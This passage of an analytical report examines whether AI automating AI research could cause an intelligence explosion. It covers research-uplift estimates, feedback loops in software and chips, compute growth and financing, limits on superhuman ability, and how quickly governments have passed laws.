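| Anthropic, if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, if it began with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 times |

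The 4.3 figure is probably a poor guide to the trend, because it comes from a short period with one unusually large jump, to Mythos Preview. The 1.4 figure is harder to dismiss. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Ten months later, AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's attempt to separate the causes of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

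On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. This is consistent with the Redwood and AI Futures conversions, which turn a real fourfold uplift into a speed-up of 1.6 to 1.8. The match only weakly supports both numbers, because each involves a lot of guesswork, but it does count against Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40.

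In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how much a private version can add. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

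METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. However, its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the shadow evaluations suggest other abilities may be improving more slowly.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A doubling of speed doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating by itself, because Anthropic's chips and staff have been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for progress to accelerate without that growth. The product of three numbers has to be above 1:

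r × (gain in research productivity per ECI point) × (ECI points per e-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 and use 6.5 for the last number, the ECI points that AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e. The gain per point therefore has to be at least:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers' uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, the gain per point was:

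ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9%

The uplift would have had to be about 12-fold to reach 15% per point. By this calculation, AI progress is speeding up but would not keep accelerating without more chips and staff.

The result depends on r, which is very uncertain. The table uses Chan and colleagues' value of r and the range of growth rates for algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Everything else stays the same.

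| Assumption | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 42% | About 790-fold |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| Chan and colleagues' estimate | 1.39 | 11% | 6-fold |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

With tenfold growth in efficiency, Anson Ho's central guess, a fourfold uplift would already be enough. However, 9% per ECI point is probably too high as an average. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate for Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the ECI comparison. It also describes how much more people get done, and people are only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point, which is below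 every threshold in the table.

An average can also hide a rising trend. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised the uplift from 1 to 1.25, and the next eight raised it from 1.25 to 4. The gain would have been about 3% a point at first and 15% later, so the most recent models would have been at the threshold even though the average was 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The rapid growth in the share of work that Claude leads is also evidence that the gain has been rising.

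Companies could replace this calculation with a measurement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure such gains in randomized trials. For example, after its next release, a company could keep half of its research teams on the old model for a few weeks and compare their progress with that of the other half.

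## Whether faster chip design and production would add to the speed

The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration assume a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more, and AI could help design and manufacture them. Better software combined with better and more plentiful chips might keep progress accelerating, even if better software alone couldn't. Whether this could happen within a few years also depends on how soon those chips would arrive.

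### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (TSMC) and make the machines that print them (ASML), and the same factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

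| Loop | Delay before an improvement helps AI | Chance that the loop alone would keep progress accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A day or more for changes to a finished model, about three months to train a new one | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Weeks before factories start printing a new design, many months to print a large stock | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a chip factory | About 80% |

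New chips also need data centers to run in. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These percentages are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop, chip production, is rated the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, at least while raw materials last. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Bloom and his colleagues found that chip research has become harder, but chips have improved so much faster than research effort has grown that the returns still look high. Davidson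 and his co-authors expect lower returns in future, partly because AI would add thinking but not laboratories, and partly because chips are getting closer to physical limits.

They expect AI to take over software research first. Chip research would come later because its experiments happen in the physical world, and because chip researchers learn much of their craft from senior colleagues, so AI companies have little of it as training data. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

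### What AI does in chip design now

AI has helped with parts of chip design for years. In 2021, Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error how to arrange the main blocks of a chip and could do so within hours. Google used it on its own AI chips, but engineers still decided what the blocks should do.

Newer systems attempt the whole design. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the developer Verkor reports that its AI agents took 80 hours to go from concept to physical layout for VerTQ, a chip for running language models. Verkor's earlier version had trouble with overall chip architecture and signal timing, and needed very precise instructions.

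Other projects keep people in charge. *RFChipAgent* (Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from Qualcomm and Berkeley that design analog and radio circuits under human supervision. In tests on amplifiers for weak radio signals, the agents produced large savings in design effort. Those circuits are very different from AI processors, but analog design is one of the most labor-intensive parts of chip design. Nvidia also uses agents to speed up its chip engineering (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, plans to make seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

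*Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) makes the most ambitious forecast, that fully autonomous design will be "tens to hundreds of times faster" than design with people involved. The paper presents this as an opinion, and a recent test suggests that agents have a long way to go. Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. That score doesn't contradict Verkor's 80 hours, because Verkor tried its system on many designs and published four of them. Its results show what agents can do at their best, and the benchmark is a better guide to how often they succeed.

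### Why a better design takes time to matter

Suppose engineers need two years to design a chip and factories need another year to make it in large numbers. If AI made the design work 50 times as fast, the design would take about two weeks, but the whole process would still take more than a year, so new generations of chips would arrive only about three times as often.

Even the first finished chips add little to total computing power, because so many older chips already exist. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate from the growth of Nvidia's sales that factories need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. The table assumes factories produce at that rate throughout, and shows total computing power as a multiple of the existing stock's.

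| Months after production starts | Factories keep the old design | New chip is twice as fast | New chip is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

A chip that is twice as fast raises the world's computing power by only 20% after three months and 50% after a year, compared with what the old design would have given. An algorithm that needs half the compute has the effect of doubling the speed of every chip a company owns as soon as the company starts using it. A company can shorten the wait for faster chips to make a difference by giving its first ones to its researchers, but it can't eliminate the wait.

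Improvements in manufacturing take longer still. If AI designed a better version of ASML's printing machines, somebody would have to build the machines and install them in factories before they could print any chips.

### How weak loops can add up

Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive. In the model, growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

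A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that each doubling of research effort makes software 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as efficient and chips 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Those are returns to research effort of 0.7 and 0.5. If only software improves, a doubling of effort lets the company run 1.6 times as many AI researchers, which is less than a doubling, so progress slows. If only chips improve, it slows even more. If both improve, the two gains multiply:

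1.6 × 1.4 ≈ 2.3 times as many AI researchers

The workforce more than doubles, so the next round brings a larger gain. The combined returns are 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is above 1.

| Round | Doublings of research effort, software only | Chips only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2.07 |

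Higher income can also make up for a low return on chip research. If that return were only 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow. But if each doubling of research effort also raised the company's income enough to buy 15% more chips (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

The example ignores the long delays in designing and producing chips. A round of improvement might take three months with software alone, but a year or more if it involves new chips. The combined feedback loops could therefore be strong enough to produce explosive growth and still be slow to start.

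In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Automating that 5% doesn't require an economy full of robots. As in similar models, the infinity isn't literal, and most of the growth comes shortly before that point. Six years is rather long for "a few years". Two of the paper's four authors, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also built Forethought's software model, so the paper isn't an independent check on that model.

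Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links doesn't produce explosive growth until around 2060, even in its fast version. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. So their disagreement may be less about the economics than about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining work.

### More revenue, more chips

The economic loop has already started, well before AGI. Better models bring in more revenue, which AI companies spend on chips to make the next models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and was above $47 billion by May 2026.

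Companies can invest before the revenue arrives. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centers.

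Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Their willingness to lend suggests investors will bet directly on an AI company's future income. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing probably won't limit compute in the near term.

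Borrowing speeds up the loop but also makes it depend on lenders' expectations of revenue. If revenue grew more slowly than they expected, they could stop funding new chips long before AI stopped improving.

For now, customers want more than the companies can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The shortage encourages companies to buy more chips but also raises the cost of using chips for research.

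### How fast computing power is growing

Since 2022, the world's total AI computing power has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slower growth of 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling about every nine months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also been doubling every nine months since 2024. In 2023, it was growing about sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out. A total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so growth in total computing power was bound to slow unless sales growth picked up.

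There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI warns that it isn't statistically significant and might only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Computing power grows through both better chips and more chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65%, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65), and most of the increase came from making more chips. These figures cover only one supplier and one quarter, but they show why faster design alone might not add much if factories couldn't also expand.

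A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Such growth can't go on for long, because a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year, while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, would own all of it in a little over five years.

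### Power, money and places to build

AI chips already use tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York State. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The gap suggests that companies get roughly 1.4 times as much computing from each unit of power every year, mostly from better chips. For companies to keep expanding computing capacity at the current pace without new power, AI-designed chips would have to raise efficiency much faster than that.

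Suitable sites are also scarce. A developer needs a large power connection, permits and equipment as well as land, which is why Anthropic's project uses five sites with several developers. If local opposition costs a company a site with power and permits, it may have to wait years for another, even if it has plenty of money.

Capital spending is becoming large even for the biggest companies. Theirs reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI projects over $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, twice its earlier share, and three more doublings would bring it to about 11%.

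Some people in the industry think money is already the main limit. The Information cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a projection that meeting demand in 2030 could take almost $7 trillion of investment. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence from Anthropic, because lenders might finance $50 billion for one fast-growing company but not a hundred times as much for a whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

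AGI would probably loosen the limit on money first, but power plants and chip factories would still take time to build.

### The first years after AGI

Most new chips in the first year or two after AGI will come from factories that already exist and go into data centers that companies have already started building. AI could improve chip designs and help factories produce more with the machines they have, but it would have little time to add new factories.

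How much these chips matter depends on how fast software improves. The next table assumes that algorithmic efficiency now triples every year and that the compute available for training grows 2.6-fold, like the world's total. The last column gives chips' share of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Speed of software progress after AI takes over the research | Software gain in the first year | Gain from chips in the first year | Share from chips |
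|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 47% |
| Twice as fast | 9-fold | 2.6-fold | 30% |
| Eight times as fast | About 6,600-fold | 2.6-fold | 10% |

Chips would hardly matter in the first year if software progress sped up eightfold, as in Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, but they would provide almost half of the total progress if software progress didn't speed up at all, as the steady-progress view allows. They would matter even more if research needed ever bigger experiments.

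Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, mostly within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster, so progress never visibly pauses. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly but slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and chips speed up progress again only later. In the gradual one, improvements in software and chip technology together aren't enough to accelerate progress. It begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand the whole supply chain.

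In the bumpy scenario, the wait for hardware could last years. The paper treats a thousandfold gain in effective compute as roughly equal to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At 2.6-fold growth a year, chips alone would take about seven years to provide another such gain. Even if AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate of computing power, it would take more than three and a half years.

Faster chip design and production are unlikely to make AI superhuman within a year of AGI if better software alone can't. They could well do so over five or ten years, because they can keep progress going after the easy software improvements run out. Doubting that software alone could cause an intelligence explosion is a good reason to expect a slower one, but not to rule one out.

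## How far above human ability AI could go, and in which fields

Comparing brains with computers gives some reason to think that people are not close to the best that any thinking system can do. If they were, AI could stall just above human level however fast research went.

### Brains and computers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the advantages a machine mind would have over a brain. The table covers several of them and adds energy use, where the brain does better.

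| | Human brain | Computers that run AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often the basic parts can switch | About 200 times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 meters a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million meters a second |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a data center |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one H100 chip |
| Copying | Impossible | As quick as copying a large file |
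| Passing on what it has learned | By speech, writing and practice | By copying the trained model |

Computers don't think ten million times as fast as brains, even though the first row makes them look that fast. A brain's roughly 100 trillion connections all work at once, while a chip needs an enormous number of steps to produce one word. Each copy of an early-2025 model is estimated to have written about ten words a second, only a few times as fast as people talk.

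Signal speed also limits how large a brain can be. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a brain and back within ten milliseconds, a brain whose signals travel at 120 meters a second can't be more than about 60 centimeters across. At the speed of light, the limit is 1,500 kilometers.

Brains also learn under constraints that AI doesn't share. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden point out that a brain can't reuse the same connections in different places, as transformers do, and that each connection adjusts only to what happens near it. The genome holds at most about a billion bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning method can be. But chips have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. And evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning method together, while a company with a fixed stock of chips can change only the software.

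*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compared several methods of estimating the answer, after consultation with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. These suggested that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

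An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | H100s per brain | Electricity per hour | Brains that a million H100s could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | Less than a cent | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 7 cents | 1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $7 | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $70,000 | 1 |

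The brain's energy advantage therefore matters little unless the true figure is near the top of Carlsmith's range. In the middle two rows, the electricity costs less than a researcher's wage, although the chips cost much more than the electricity.

Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, says neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this. His figures also assume enough memory, fast enough connections between chips, and the right software, which might be very hard to create. The most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's, so the minimum computing power needed could be lower than any of these estimates.

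### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three ways AI could surpass people: thinking faster, working in larger numbers, or thinking better. An AI that is as good as a person and 30 times as fast can do thirty people's jobs one after another, but thirty AIs working at human speed can't always keep up with it. If a project takes a person 3,000 hours and every step depends on the last, the fast AI finishes in 100 hours, while the thirty slower ones still need 3,000 because they can't divide the work.

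More researchers or faster ones don't help with a problem if none of them would ever have the necessary idea. That takes better thinking, which is harder to measure than number or speed. In Greenblatt's example, a millionfold gain in effective compute brings 1,000 times as many AI researchers but makes each only four times as fast, and the gain in quality is a guess. So a million times more effective compute doesn't make AI anything like a million times smarter.

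### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden's simulation needs an estimate of how far software could improve before it reaches its limits. They start from the efficiency of human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, uses:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train. People would then learn 10,000 times (four factors of ten) as efficiently as that AI. Because the estimates for AI and for people are both uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen this to between two and six factors of ten. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, would produce the same spread by itself.

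They then ask how much better than human learning any learning could be, and guess at seven sources of improvement.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of the same size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 times | 100 times |
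| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 times | 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 times | 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 times | 10 times |
| All seven multiplied | About 7,000 times | About 90 trillion times |

That is about 4 to 14 factors of ten, but they lower the upper end of this range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 needed to catch up with human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 in their model. At recent rates of progress, each factor of ten takes about a year.

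The largest guess in the table is also one of the least certain. Under one rule for training language models, a model should learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of its adjustable values. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's connections as adjustable values and each second of life as one piece of data. By that count, a person gets about two million times less data than the rule requires. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and a second of sight and sound may contain much more than one piece of data. Without this row, six of the seven sources remain, and their product falls to between three and nine factors of ten.

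Even the low end of the total, a millionfold gain, is also far larger than the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Davidson and Houlden give this gap as a reason for skepticism, and they call how far away the limits are a "massive remaining uncertainty".

Neither end of the range deserves much weight. The weaker conclusion, that human learning falls well short of the best possible, has better support, because people with nearly identical brains differ greatly in ability and no person can read everything written in even one field.

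### Narrow and broad ability

Even if AI has room to improve in general, it may not improve equally in every field. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating "narrow" ability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ability, which is useful in the wider economy. In their model, only narrow ability feeds back into AI research, so algorithms can improve faster and faster while broad ability lags behind.

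Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms carries over to it:

strength of the feedback in algorithms + change in the carry-over > 1

The second term is zero if the carry-over stays constant and negative if it shrinks. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes half as long as the last, so the first term is 2. In the last two columns, the carry-over falls by 60% with each doubling, so the second term is about −1.3 and the sum is about 0.7.

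| Doubling | Months it takes | Broad gain, constant carry-over | Gain per month | Broad gain, shrinking carry-over | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 points | 1.7 | 20 points | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 points | 3.3 | 8 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 points | 6.7 | 3.2 points | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20 points | 13.3 | 1.3 points | 0.9 |

In both cases, an AI company's algorithms would be improving eight times as fast by the fourth doubling. But in the second case, progress would slow down at a hospital using the company's models.

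Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow ability to advance quickly first, mostly in work that a computer can check. They admit that splitting narrow from general ability so cleanly is a strong simplification. For instance, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from very few examples while it works, and its advantage could then spread quickly to other fields.

### Proofs that a computer can check

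Mathematics is the best evidence so far that AI can surpass people in a whole field. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis implies that prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution, and mathematicians widely considered it the most important open problem in their field. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) reports that only weeks earlier, experts had suggested AI might be ready to prove it by 2050.

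The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified this one the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic.

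Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reports that OpenAI also put its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, fully into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October and that human experts have since worked through the proof. According to Neuroskeptic, other AI agents had also produced several very serious proofs with no human input by the end of November.

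A person who wrote 1,000 lines of Lean every day would need about 47 years to write 17 million, so speed or numbers clearly played a part. It is harder to tell how much better the thinking was. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, a breadth few people could match. But Neuroskeptic points out that Lean lets an AI try a vast number of ideas and discard the ones that fail, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many failed here.

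Alpöge also spent months guiding the work, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). His guidance leaves some doubt about what Claude could have done alone. That doubt matters less for the field as a whole, because most of OpenAI's hundreds of October results each came from a single prompt.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook them in arguably the hardest kind of human thinking. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof should give people insight, which this one doesn't yet do. They have a point about what mathematics is for, and AI that can't explain its results isn't superhuman at every part of a mathematician's job. But AI has still settled a problem that the best mathematicians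 couldn't.

### Office work and robots

AI does much worse at some ordinary work than at some expert work. For example, GPT-6 Astra gets almost everything right on a test of research mathematics but fails more than half the tasks on a test of office work.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes the job without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it corrected half of its mistakes, that would rise to about 60%.

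Robots would have the same problem. If a robot handled 1,000 parts a day on a production line and succeeded 95% of the time, somebody would have to deal with about 50 failures each day.

Superhuman AI, as defined at the start, only has to excel at intellectual work, so unreliable robots wouldn't rule it out. They would still limit what it could accomplish, because many sciences require physical experiments.

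### What intelligence is worth when experiments are slow

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic argues that a lack of proofs almost never holds biology back, and that nobody can have perfect confidence in experimental data. An AI could propose a million explanations of a disease in a day, but it couldn't rule out the wrong ones by running a program.

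An AI that reasons better than human scientists might need fewer experiments, because it could get more out of existing data and choose more informative tests. The best example in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories over decades, and by 2022 it had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody had determined by experiment. But AlphaFold depended on that earlier laboratory work, and few other questions in biology have such a large and clean collection of answers to learn from.

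Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* makes an extreme version of the reply, arguing that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But considering a hypothesis is much easier than knowing it is true. Physics also has a few simple laws that somebody might guess, while the details of a cell are largely accidents of evolution, which even a perfect reasoner would have to look up or measure.

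Better reasoning could still make experiments much smaller. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a drug that raises recovery to 55%, but only about 90 to detect one that raises it to 70%. If AI designed drugs that worked that much better, or found the patients most likely to benefit, trials could shrink by a factor of 17.

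Smaller trials aren't necessarily shorter. Suppose a discovery now takes one year of thinking and four years of experiments. If AI made the thinking instant, the discovery would still take four years, so progress would be only 1.25 times as fast. If AI also halved the time spent on experiments, progress would be 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the four years of experiments to six months. It might do that by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts how patients will do years later, but researchers would first have to follow patients for those years to check the prediction.

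## Whether governments could respond in time

Lawmaking also has steps that more intelligence can't shorten much. Elections happen on fixed dates, legislators have to reach an agreement, and companies need time to comply. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

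The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law. After full automation of AI research, a 512-fold improvement in AI software could take 17 months, 40 months or nine years, depending mainly on the returns to research effort. A legislature that started work at full automation and moved at the EU's speed would finish 22 months after the improvement in the first case, at about the same time in the second, and years before it in the third.

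### From proposal to force

The starting points in the table aren't perfectly comparable, because some measures are timed from a formal bill and others from a disaster or the opening of talks.

| Measure | Start | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland proposes it at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2024, with most duties later | 3 years 3 months |
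| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Formal talks begin, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl disaster, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | Draft, April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
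| US bank rescue | Treasury's proposal, September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 days |
| US pandemic relief (CARES Act) | Senate bill, March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 days |

The EU's AI Act shows how a draft law can become outdated before it passes. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed the Act, and the original draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. Bans on a few uses took effect in February 2025, followed by rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or later, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

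Treaties can be slower still. France and China tested their first nuclear weapons while diplomats discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol took effect more than 14 years after chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, although it looks fast in the table. The final talks went quickly partly because scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer in 1985 and a few companies made most of the chemicals. A few companies also make the most advanced AI, which should help, but none of them has a safer substitute to sell.

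The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect six months after Chernobyl. It needed only three countries to join, and none had to give up a reactor, because it obliges countries only to tell each other about accidents that could affect them. An agreement to report AI accidents could probably move at a similar speed, but an agreement to stop building something valuable would probably take longer.

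### What made the emergency laws fast

In both 2008 and 2020, the damage was obvious before Congress acted. In 2008, Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, collapsed five days before the Treasury sent Congress its proposal. When the House of Representatives voted down the first version, the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. In the week before Congress passed the CARES Act in 2020, more than three million Americans applied for unemployment benefits.

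Both laws also mostly handed out money through existing agencies, which provokes less opposition than restricting a profitable industry. And they left a lot undecided. Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion, expecting it to buy bad mortgage investments from banks. Within two weeks, the Treasury decided to buy shares in the banks instead.

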